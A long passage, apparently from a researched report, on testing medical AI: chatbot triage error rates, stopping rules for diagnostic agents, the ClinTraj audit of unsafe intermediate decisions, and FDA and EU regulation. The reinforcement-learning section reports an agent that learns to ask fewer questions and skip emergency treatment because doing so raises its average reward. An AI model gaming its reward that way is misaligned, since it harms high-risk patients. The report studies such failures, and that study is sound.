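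All the models ranked patients well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.95 and 0.99. By default, the newer models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and wrongly sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to an emergency department. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% and wrongly sent about 10%. Yamin and colleagues also told the models how bad each type of error was. If a miss is five times as bad as a needless referral, a model should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency is above 1 / (1 + 5), or 17%. When they gave GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, a ratio of five or ten, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% without more false alarms.

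Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against over-referral explains much of the under-triage. It doesn't explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The test also relied on the same disputed labels. Most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated, and some models responded weakly to the stated ratios, so a hospital using this method would have to check the resulting threshold on its own cases.

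The best threshold also depends on how common emergencies are among the chatbot's users. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency. A chatbot that performs like ChatGPT Health in the test would find about 10 of them and send 98 other people to hospital needlessly. One that catches 97% of emergencies and wrongly sends 20% of other users to hospital would find about 19 and send 196 people needlessly. That is about ten more needless visits for each extra emergency found. In the vignettes, where one case in nine was an emergency, it would be fewer than two. Ten more visits may well be justified to catch one case of ketoacidosis, but needless visits also lengthen the wait for other patients, and the FDA counts over-referral as a harm.

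### Real users and newer models

A chatbot's good advice helps only if people describe their symptoms well and act on the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, using either one of three chatbots or a source of their own choice. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people with a chatbot chose the right course of action less than 44% of the time, no better than the other group. This is evidence against assuming that conversation will correct a chatbot's mistakes. But the participants were imagining an illness, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

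Most studies of actual patients are about other kinds of triage software. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%, although the studies defined these errors differently. In one study, 53% of the patients whom the software rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The reviewers found no reports of serious harm caused by the software.

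Newer chatbots still miss urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots' replies to questions about breathing problems. The advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1.

In July 2026 OpenAI launched a new version of its health feature for adults in the United States, and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available. OpenAI had found that, among people with access to the original, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so a test of the dedicated space did not cover most of them. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals than older models or physicians writing their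 own replies, based on 3,500 replies compared by a panel of physicians. Neither announcement gives a rate of under-triage or over-triage.

### What a valid test needs

A test needs to cover many different emergencies, including some that are still developing. A chatbot that recognised all of 100 unrelated emergencies could still have a true miss rate as high as 3%, and testing it on just two illnesses, 32 times each, gives far less assurance. Several physicians should set the correct answers and publish how often they disagreed, especially for vignettes without measurements.

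Researchers should present each case in several formats, with both free-text and fixed-choice replies. The urgency scale needs a band for same-day care, and people should check how the judges classify conditional advice. If a chatbot's score changes greatly with the format, researchers should report the full range of scores.

The chatbot must also be able to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every chatbot receives the same facts if it asks for them. In the ketoacidosis case, a chatbot would receive a high ketone reading only if it asked for one, and the researchers would score the advice it then gave. Some scripted patients should have no meter or forget to mention a symptom, as some real patients do.

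Studies also need to measure over-triage, since a chatbot that sent everyone to an emergency department would never miss an emergency. Researchers should report both types of error at several thresholds and estimate the number of needless visits for a realistic mix of users. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, so a low miss rate alone may only reflect a more cautious threshold. Researchers also need to test the product that people use, and repeat the test when the company changes the model.

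## Diagnostic agents that decide when to stop testing

Like a chatbot that asks questions, a diagnostic agent has to decide when it has asked enough, but it can also order tests. At each step it has a leading diagnosis and a proposed next test, and it can run the test, give the diagnosis or defer to a doctor. If it stops too early, it may miss a dangerous disease, but if it stops too late, the patient waits longer and may have an unnecessary scan.

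The threshold rule implies that an agent should stop testing when no further result could change the patient's care. To apply the rule, the agent needs a good estimate of how likely its current diagnosis is to be wrong, but language models tend to commit too soon. Doctors make the same mistake, known as premature closure, which *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes as the reasoning error most often implicated in misdiagnosis. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five leading models on 500 medical exam questions with the correct option removed, and the models still chose an answer 55% to 81% of the time. Prompts that stressed safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

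The evidence that a model skips would often have helped. For *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers gave models the missing evidence in cases that the models had diagnosed too early. Where the early diagnosis had been wrong, the models now ranked the right disease first in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases that unfolded in stages and found that prompts allowing them to hold back a diagnosis helped only a little.

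### A separate program that accepts or rejects the diagnosis

Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, tested CROS (Clinical Risk-constrained Optimal Stopping), a method that takes the stopping decision away from the language model. The agent still makes the diagnosis and chooses the tests, but a separate program decides whether to accept the current diagnosis, let the agent run the next test or send the patient to a doctor.

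The researchers built a benchmark from the records of 1,834 people who went to a US emergency department with abdominal pain. Each person had one of nine diagnoses, such as appendicitis, pancreatitis or "nonspecific abdominal pain". The agent starts with the patient's history, main complaint and first measurements, and can request 12 kinds of test. Each test has a cost in arbitrary units, from 0.2 for repeating the vital signs to 20 for an MRI scan. Deferring to a doctor costs 10.

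At every step, an error ranker made up of decision trees estimates how likely the agent's current diagnosis is to be wrong. Its inputs include the probabilities that the agent gives to the nine diagnoses, the gap between the top two, the share of tests that returned no result and the agent's signal that it is ready to stop. The ranker separated wrong diagnoses from right ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.853, compared with 0.715 for the agent's highest probability and 0.552 for its stop signal, which was barely better than chance.

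A stopping rule combines a threshold for the estimated error with a limit on the number of tests. One rule had a threshold of 0.33 and a limit of three tests. Suppose a patient's estimated error is 0.45 at the start, 0.38 after a blood count and 0.29 after a urine test. CROS then accepts the diagnosis. If the estimate were still above 0.33 after the third test, the patient would go to a doctor.

CROS therefore adjusts to the chance of a wrong diagnosis, but not to how much the mistake would harm the patient. It counts mistaking appendicitis for a stomach infection the same as the reverse, although a missed appendicitis is far more dangerous.

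Wu and Rus combined 13 limits on the number of tests with ten thresholds for each to make 130 possible rules. One version of their method, CROS-Mix, assigns each patient at random to one of three rules, because a mixture can meet the researchers' targets at a lower cost than any single rule on the list. Two patients with identical records could get different care by chance, which a hospital might find hard to defend.

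### Testing error and coverage together

The researchers required that at most 25% of the agent's own diagnoses be wrong and that its coverage be at least 70%. Without the coverage limit, an agent could achieve a low error rate by deferring almost everyone.

A low error rate in one sample could be luck, so CROS uses an exact binomial test for each limit. "Exact" means that the test calculates the probability directly instead of relying on an approximation that works only in large samples. Suppose n patients take part, the agent diagnoses M of them and E of those diagnoses are wrong. The two tests calculate

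p_error = P(X ≤ E), where X ~ Binomial(M, 0.25)

p_coverage = P(Y ≥ M), where Y ~ Binomial(n, 0.70)

The first line gives the chance of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true error rate were 25%. The second gives the chance of seeing this many diagnoses or more if the true coverage were 70%. A rule passes if both probabilities are below 5%, so its overall p-value is the larger of the two.

In the calibration sample of 367 patients, CROS-Mix diagnosed 280 and got 51 wrong. If its true error rate were 25%, we would expect about 70 errors, and the chance of 51 or fewer would be 0.43%. If its true coverage were 70%, it would diagnose about 257 patients, and the chance of 280 or more would be 0.44%. CROS-Mix therefore passed both tests.

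These calculations are valid only if the researchers fix the error ranker, the thresholds, the list of rules, the order of testing and any random assignment before they see the correct diagnoses of the calibration patients. Suppose a team tries 12 rules whose true error rates are all just over the limit. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. A team that reported only the rule that passed would be presenting a lucky result as evidence of safety. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of rules, so that each of the 12 has at most a 0.42% chance of passing by luck.

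Adjusting a rule after looking at the results has the same effect, but nobody can count how many alternatives the team has implicitly tried, so no simple correction works. A team that changes anything after seeing the diagnoses needs to test the new version on new patients.

If the team follows this procedure and future patients resemble the calibration patients, the chance of approving a rule that breaks either limit is at most 5%. This holds even if the error ranker is poor, because its rules would then fail the tests.

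### What CROS achieved, and why it is exploratory

Wu and Rus developed their rules on 1,100 patients, calibrated them on 367 and evaluated them on another 367. The table shows the evaluation results.

| Stopping rule | Coverage | Errors among the agent's own diagnoses | All patients who got a wrong diagnosis from the agent | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose at once | 100% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 0 |
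| Agent decides when to stop | 100% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 1.5 |
| Run all 12 tests | 100% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 12 |
| Agent decides, but defers if unsure | 77.4% | 23.2% | 18.0% | 1.5 |
| CROS-Mix | 78.8% | 16.9% | 13.3% | 0.7 |

The drop from 30.8% to 16.9% overstates the benefit of CROS, because CROS passed about a fifth of the patients to doctors, who can also make mistakes. The agent that deferred when unsure is a fairer comparison. At about the same coverage, CROS-Mix's error rate was 6.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 10.5).

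The agent's error rate was lowest after one test, at 27.5%, and rose to 34.3% after all 12. This may be partly because the benchmark could return only the results of tests that the patients' doctors had ordered. About two-thirds of the agent's requests returned no result, and only 13% of the patients had a recorded computed tomography scan. We therefore can't tell from this study how the agent would do if it could order a scan itself.

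CROS-Mix also ran fewer than one test per patient on average, so most of its gain seems to come from choosing whom to defer rather than when to stop testing. A rule that never ran a test had an error rate of 20.2% at 85.0% coverage, although it failed the calibration tests.

Wu and Rus call their results exploratory and do not claim that the system is safe. They had already seen the correct diagnoses of the calibration and evaluation patients while developing the method, so the 5% guarantee does not apply. When they divided the development patients in 20 different ways and rebuilt the rules each time, CROS-Mix passed only six times, while the best single rule passed 15 times. The data came from one hospital, no clinicians checked the diagnosis labels, and the agent was a small language model from 2024. Some patients' histories already named a diagnosis. When the researchers removed these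 names, CROS-Mix's error rate rose to 18.4%, though the increase could have been due to chance.

For a study that could support a safety claim, the researchers want a signed, dated plan and a group of patients whose outcomes nobody on the team has seen. If no rule passes, the team should report that result and not substitute the best failed rule.

### A safe average can hide an unsafe group

The two limits apply to all patients together, and the error rate differed widely between diseases. The table comes from one random run of CROS-Mix, in which 47 of 288 diagnoses were wrong (16.3%).

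| Patient's recorded diagnosis | Patients | Diagnosed by the agent | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 89 | 85 | 3 (4%) |
| Bowel obstruction | 51 | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Gallbladder or bile duct disease | 61 | 41 | 3 (7%) |
| Kidney stone pain | 10 | 8 | 1 (13%) |
| Urinary infection | 33 | 25 | 4 (16%) |
| Stomach or bowel inflammation | 44 | 32 | 6 (19%) |
| Pancreatitis | 36 | 27 | 9 (33%) |
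| Diverticulitis | 26 | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Nonspecific abdominal pain | 17 | 10 | 10 (100%) |

Appendicitis and bowel obstruction made up 44% of the agent's diagnoses but only five of its errors, so they pulled the average error rate well below 25%. The agent misdiagnosed half of the patients with diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall that can lead to a perforation. The ten errors in patients with nonspecific pain are probably less dangerous, because the agent named a specific disease in people whose doctors had found none.

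Other medical systems have the same weakness. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes software that silences false alarms in intensive care while keeping the risk of silencing a real one below a limit. With the limit set at 5%, the overall risk was within it. But the risk was 7.5% (16 of 213) among the 6% of alarms without a usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9% for the rest. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited predictions of how Alzheimer's disease would develop. The method gave a range for each patient and was designed so that a stated share of the ranges would contain the true outcome. It achieved that share overall, but fell short for the highest-risk group in 57 of the 68 combinations of group, model and target checked.

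### How many rare cases a test needs

Testing each high-risk group separately would solve this problem, but it takes many patients. Suppose an agent's true error rate in a group is 5%. The chance that it gets n cases in a row right is 0.95^n. For 58 cases this is just over 5%, and for 59 it is 4.8%. A run of 59 cases without an error therefore rules out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. For an error rate of 1%, the run must be 299 cases long, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. In general,

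n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − e),

rounded up, where C is the confidence required and e is the highest acceptable error rate. Factories use the same formula to decide how many items to inspect, as Quality Digest explains.

If 2% of emergency department patients are high-risk, a hospital would need about 2,950 patients to find 59 who are. It would need more if the agent made even one mistake.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Errors in the test | High-risk cases needed | Total patients needed if 2% are high-risk |
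|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 5% | 1 | 93 | 4,650 |
| 5% | 2 | 124 | 6,200 |
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 14,950 |

Researchers must choose the row in advance. If they plan for 59 cases, see one error and then continue to 93, they give the agent a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

These totals are optimistic because only the agent's own diagnoses count towards its error rate. If it defers half of the high-risk patients, the hospital needs 5,900 patients instead of 2,950. If a hospital wants 95% confidence in five high-risk groups at once, it could hold each group to 99%, which takes 90 error-free cases per group instead of 59. A hospital would expect only about seven high-risk patients in a sample of 367, the size of CROS's calibration sample. If the agent diagnosed all seven correctly, its true error rate in that group could still be as high as 35%.

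Much larger studies can also have too few patients in some subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 women with cancer. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* estimates that 67% of the reported datasets for tuberculosis software may be too small to compare its accuracy in men and women.

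Researchers can reduce the total by recruiting high-risk patients from several hospitals, although the sample must still resemble the patients the agent will see. A hospital could also send every patient in an untested group to a doctor, which lowers coverage by at most two percentage points if the group is 2% of patients. This works only if staff can identify the patients in advance, as with those on chemotherapy, so it doesn't protect someone whose danger comes from an undiagnosed disease. Wu and Rus recommend that developers describe groups with too few patients as "unsupported rather than safe".

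### Rewarding the right answer can teach the wrong habit

CROS adds a stopping rule to a finished agent. Developers can also try to teach an agent when to stop through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) found that this training can improve an agent's average performance while making it worse for the patients in most danger.

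Researchers trained a small medical language model in three simulated clinics, which handled repeat prescriptions, chest or abdominal pain, and doses of blood-thinning medicine. Each simulated patient has a hidden level of risk. The agent can ask about findings, such as symptoms, one at a time before choosing an action. Its reward is the value of that action for that patient, minus 0.03 for each question, so an action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Because the researchers had written the rules of the simulation, they could calculate the best strategy, which averaged about 3.9 questions per patient in the chest and abdominal pain clinic.

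One training method rewarded the agent only for the final result, after the deduction for questions. Another also gave credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's hidden risk, measured as the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible risk level. If two levels are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If an answer changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.33. The agent then receives a credit of 0.2 times the reduction, or about 0.07, which is more than the 0.03 deducted for asking. It receives no credit for repeating a question. The researchers used the credit only in training and scored every agent in the final test by the original reward.

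| Training, chest and abdominal pain | Average reward | Average reward, high-risk patients | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Reward for the final result only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

When rewarded only for the final result, the agent learned to ask fewer questions. For one simulated patient with a high-risk abdominal condition, the best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, which earned a reward of 0.83. In half of its 12 attempts, the agent asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17.

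The average reward favors this habit because emergencies are rare. Asking 0.7 fewer questions raises the reward by about 0.02 per patient. The loss of 0.062 on high-risk patients lowers the average by only 0.002 when spread over all 60 test patients. The average therefore rises even though care for high-risk patients gets worse.

The test set for this clinic contained only two high-risk patients, so the results in the high-risk column are not reliable estimates. For those two patients, the agent trained with credit for questions did no better than the untrained model. The evidence is better for the 35 patients at moderate risk. The researchers gave each agent 12 attempts at every patient. Averaged over three training runs, at least one attempt came close to the best strategy for 38% of these patients when the agent was rewarded only for the final result, and for 67% when it received credit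 for questions.

The other clinics give more reason for caution. In the clinic for repeat prescriptions, the researchers first trained the agent on examples of good practice and then applied reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only the final result, the average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the reward for the seven high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Giving credit for questions hardly helped, with a high-risk reward of 0.043. In the dosing clinic, the agent asked about one question per patient when it got too little credit and four when it got too much, while the best strategy needed about three. A developer would have to find the right amount for each task. Because the researchers made up the patients and the value of each action, the study can show how training goes wrong but not how often real patients would be harmed.

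### Harm on the way to a correct diagnosis

CROS scores the final diagnosis, but a hospital patient can be harmed days before anyone makes one. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed ClinTraj, an audit that examines every decision along the way. They replayed 300 cases step by step, with 1,298 decision points in total: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from a US hospital and 108 teaching cases from several specialties.

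At each decision point, an AI system received only the results available so far and its own earlier decisions. It had to propose diagnoses, tests and treatment, and recommend whether to keep the patient in hospital. Seven systems were tested on the Chinese cases and four on the others. Reviewers rated the potential harm of each decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and Chen and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or 3 as potentially unsafe.

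In the Chinese hospital cases, 55.2% of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for the US hospital cases and 39.6% for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest single model in the Chinese cases, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, and 35.2% of those included such a decision.

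The most common type of failure was omitting an urgent action, at 42.0%, while premature closure accounted for 15.0%. An agent could therefore pass both of CROS's tests and still leave out a treatment the patient needed on the first day.

The share of runs with at least one unsafe decision also rises with the number of decisions. The Chinese cases had about four decision points before the final one. If a quarter of decisions were unsafe and they fell at random, 68% of runs would include at least one. The US cases were longer and the teaching cases shorter, which may explain part of the difference between them.

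### When someone corrects the agent

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after an agent makes a mistake. They stopped each of 150 runs at its first apparent error, then continued it in several ways.

| Feedback after the error | Error gone at the next decision | New potentially unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
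| Specific correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Telling the agent to reconsider was hardly better than telling it nothing. A specific correction, which explained the problem and what to do instead, fixed most of the errors, but almost a third of the corrections were followed by a new risk. Compared with a bare rejection, a specific correction fixed about 49 more errors per 100 runs and led to about ten more new problems, so it was worth giving. Only 39.6% of the corrected runs recovered fully, meaning that the error was gone, the next decision was reasonable and no new unsafe problem appeared.

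The researchers suspect that agents keep following a correction after new test results have made it out of date. After a specific correction, 21% of the new problems were claims that the current evidence did not support, compared with 13% after a bare rejection, so this explains only some of the new problems. In the Kenyan clinics, harmful advice often stayed in the clinician's notes. ClinTraj suggests that a doctor who does spot a mistake must also check what the agent does next.

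### How far to trust the harm ratings

An AI judge rated every decision in ClinTraj, and people with clinical backgrounds then rated a sample of 300 complete runs. Three of them independently scored each decision in the sample, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The 55.2% and the other main figures are based on these human ratings, weighted to represent all 1,289 runs. The choice of ratings matters because the AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the human reviewers.

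The correction experiment relies more heavily on AI. The judge chose the first errors, and human reviewers confirmed only 84 of the 150. An AI model also wrote the corrections, and reviewers considered 72% of them clinically valid. Among the 84 confirmed errors, specific corrections were still much better than bare rejections at fixing the error but led to more new problems.

The human ratings are uncertain too. In a pilot study, ten reviewers rated the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm (kappa 0.16). The reviewers also knew each patient's final diagnosis, which can make an earlier decision look worse than it did at the time, although they were told to judge it on the evidence then available.

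ClinTraj replayed old records, so an agent's decisions could not change what happened to the patient, and a test that the real doctors never ordered could not return a result. Most of the cases were in cardiology. The audit has no matching figure for the patients' own doctors, who may also have made potentially unsafe decisions before reaching a correct diagnosis. The 55.2% is a reason to check an agent's intermediate decisions, but without that comparison it can't show whether patients would be safer with the agent.

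## What regulators ask: the FDA's proposals and European law

Regulators in the United States and the European Union decide how strictly to check medical software mainly by its intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for. A program that compares photographs of skin is a medical device if the maker sells it for finding melanoma, but not if the maker sells the same program for organising holiday pictures. Both systems sort devices into classes, from Class I for the lowest risk to Class III for the highest, and require more evidence for the higher classes.

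European law classifies diagnostic software by its function, so the class is the same for every patient. Skin Analytics' DERM is a Class III device in Europe whether it is ruling out cancer in a 25-year-old's freckle or in a 70-year-old's changing mole. A risk-adjusting system may assess those two patients differently, but its class doesn't show whether it is safe for each of them.

### One grade for the whole system

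BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes an example of this kind from the FDA's guidance on AI in drug development. A company is developing a drug that can cause a life-threatening side effect, and wants an AI model to predict which patients will have it. Patients the model rates as low-risk go home, and the rest stay in hospital for observation. The FDA grades a model's risk by how much the decision depends on it and how bad a wrong decision would be. Both are high here, so the whole model counts as high-risk.

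That grade is reasonable, but the danger lies almost entirely in one risk band. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 patients will have the side effect. One model sends 800 people home, including 8 of the 50. A more cautious model sends 600 home, including 2 of the 50. The first model is right about 83% of patients and the second about only 65%, because the second keeps many more people in hospital who won't have the side effect. But patients sent home by the first model have a 1% chance of the side effect, three times the chance for those sent home by the second. Both models would get the same grade, and in a study that reported only overall accuracy, the more dangerous one would look better.

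A maker can avoid this problem by writing the bands into the intended use, for example by stating that the software clears adults without HIV below one cutoff and adults with HIV below another. The regulator can then ask for a separate result in each group, which takes many more patients. For its sepsis alert, Bayesian Health aimed for a sensitivity above 80% in all patients combined. The test included 233 encounters with sepsis, and the margin of error was about five percentage points. If those encounters had been split into four equal groups, the margin in each would have been about ten.

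### What US law requires now

Most diagnostic software reaches the US market by one of two routes. In 510(k) clearance, which Bayesian Health used, the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. De Novo classification, which Prenosis used for its sepsis tool, is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. High-risk devices need full premarket approval.

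After clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker makes the initial decision about whether a change qualifies, and must record its reasons if it does not file. Lowering the threshold for flagging cancer would usually qualify, because it changes both sensitivity and specificity even though the model stays the same. Retraining the model would usually qualify too.

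A predetermined change control plan allows the FDA to approve certain changes in advance. The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change
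- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the change, with pass marks fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If a change passes the tests in the plan, the maker can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the maker wants a change that the plan doesn't cover, the ordinary rules apply. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

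For a sepsis alert, a plan might let the maker set a new threshold at each hospital, anywhere between 10 and 40. The maker would first have to show, on that hospital's recent records, that the alert caught at least 60% of cases both in patients over 65 and in younger ones. If the alert failed this test for older patients, the hospital would keep its old threshold. Such a plan would suit Epic's second model, which needed very different thresholds at different hospitals. But the maker has to foresee the change, because it submits the plan to the FDA with its application to market the device, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) points out.

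These rules do not apply to some clinical decision support software, which Congress excluded from the definition of a device in 2016. To be excluded, the software must advise a health professional, not a patient, and must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a laboratory test or monitor. The professional must also be able to review the basis of its advice independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance of January 2026 explains when the agency considers software to meet these conditions, and when it will choose not to enforce the device rules on software that does not meet them.

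The software that reads X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin can't use this exclusion, and neither can a chatbot that advises the public. A tool like Penda's AI Consult, which reads a clinician's typed notes and gives a reason for its advice, would have a better chance of qualifying in the United States. If it qualified, its maker could change the prompt that separates yellow alerts from red ones without applying to the FDA. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's legal status, so the maker would have to keep checking that the exclusion still applied.

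Separate thresholds make the independent review condition harder to meet. If software flags a 70-year-old at a score of 0.3 and a 40-year-old at 0.5, the doctor must know which cutoff applied, and why, to review the basis of a flag.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

These rules suit software that takes one kind of input and returns a score. Its makers test it on a representative sample of inputs. But a chatbot accepts anything a user types, and *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA acknowledging that the range of inputs may be too large for such testing to be practical.

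On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions and a 19 October deadline for comments. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in how the agency regulates, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legislation. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance years later, so formal rules for generative AI may still take some time.

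In the paper, the FDA considers grading each function of a product on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, it gives information without directing the user, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke. At the second, it directs an action, for instance by strongly urging someone to seek emergency care. At the third, it takes an action under a clinician's supervision, such as assigning a diagnosis or prescribing a drug, and at the fourth it does so alone. The second axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe.

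| What the function does | Less severe if wrong | More severe if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs an action | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Takes an action | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge how independent the software is by what it does, not by how its maker labels it. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make firm advice less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and end in an instruction, so the FDA is considering whether to assess how realistic conversations develop. It may rate functions for patients as riskier than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to notice a mistake. It also asks whether functions for generalists should be rated as riskier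 than those for specialists.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when the software acts more independently, because fewer people can stop it.

The axes leave out the patient's prior probability of disease, which affects how often the software is wrong about patients like that one and therefore how likely they are to come to harm. If a chatbot advises a 25-year-old whose chest hurts after lifting weights and a 70-year-old with diabetes who has the same pain, both conversations fall in the same place on the grid, although the older person is far more likely to be having a heart attack. Human supervision also counts in a product's favor on the first axis, but its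 quality varies. In Penda's safety study, more than half of the potentially harmful advice ended up in the clinical record.

Covington notes that the FDA also does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

### Testing software as if it were a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering an approach to pre-release evidence based on how doctors qualify, with exams first and supervised practice afterwards. The maker would test the finished product, not the language model inside it. The fullest account is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared. It lists ten elements of the exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking. A maker would use those that suited its product, and three matter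 most for a system that adjusts to patient risk.

One is recognising danger and escalating, which means directing the patient to more urgent care. The FDA would look at how long the software takes to escalate as an illness develops, whether it reassures people too readily, and whether it escalates too often. ChatGPT Health's handling of a worsening asthma attack would fit here, as would the case of the relative who played down the symptoms.

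Another element covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral. The FDA would count false confidence about disputed or outdated information as a safety failure. A test that compared stated confidence with actual errors could identify this failure in the psychiatric triage chatbots that reported high confidence for every emergency they missed.

The third is performance in subgroups, for which Innolitics lists demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. None of these is a risk band. A chatbot could do equally well for every dialect and still miss infections in people on chemotherapy. The element on clinical knowledge mentions "special populations", which might include these patients. Subgroup tests for a system that adjusts to risk would also need to cover the groups it treats differently.

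Two of the other elements concern diagnostic agents. They cover whether the software settles on a diagnosis too early and whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible action. The FDA would want makers to fix the methods and pass marks in advance and to use judges independent of the company. A language model could be a judge if it met the same standard of independence. The ClinTraj audit gives reason for caution, because its AI judge rated about twice as many decisions potentially unsafe as the human reviewers did. Independence from the maker would not have corrected that difference. The maker would also need clinicians to recheck a sample of the AI judge's ratings.

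Good exam results may not predict how software performs with patients, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm the results. Each is more rigorous than the one before and exposes patients more to the software. The right-hand column gives the closest comparison from the earlier cases.

| Step | What happens | Similar evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software processes past patients' records or images | The tests of Epic's first sepsis model on Michigan records |
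| Shadow deployment | It runs on current patients, but staff don't see its output | The silent sepsis alerts in Boston |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Volunteers who consulted chatbots about invented illnesses |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the software's work on real cases | Physicians' review of visits to Penda's clinics |
| Prospective study | Patients receive care that involves the software, sometimes in a randomised trial | The Swedish mammography trial |

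The FDA states that not every device would need a prospective study, but it has not said which risks would require which step. The first two steps can measure whether a threshold suits each group of patients. They can't show whether staff ignore an alert or trust a green tick too much, and in several of the earlier cases the benefit was lost because staff did one or the other.

The FDA also has to decide how well the software must perform. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports two possible standards, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". Depending on the intended use, the comparison might involve the software alone or the software working with a clinician. The median clinician is a weak standard for rare emergencies, because that clinician may often miss them. The agency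 also asks for advice on sample sizes and concedes that these studies may be too small for the usual tests of effectiveness.

### When sending people to hospital counts as an error

In the discussion paper, the FDA treats needless referral as a harm, so a maker could not pass the test of escalation simply by sending everyone to an emergency department. Under-escalation can delay needed care. Over-escalation can lead to unnecessary care, strain on services, anxiety and a loss of trust over time, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

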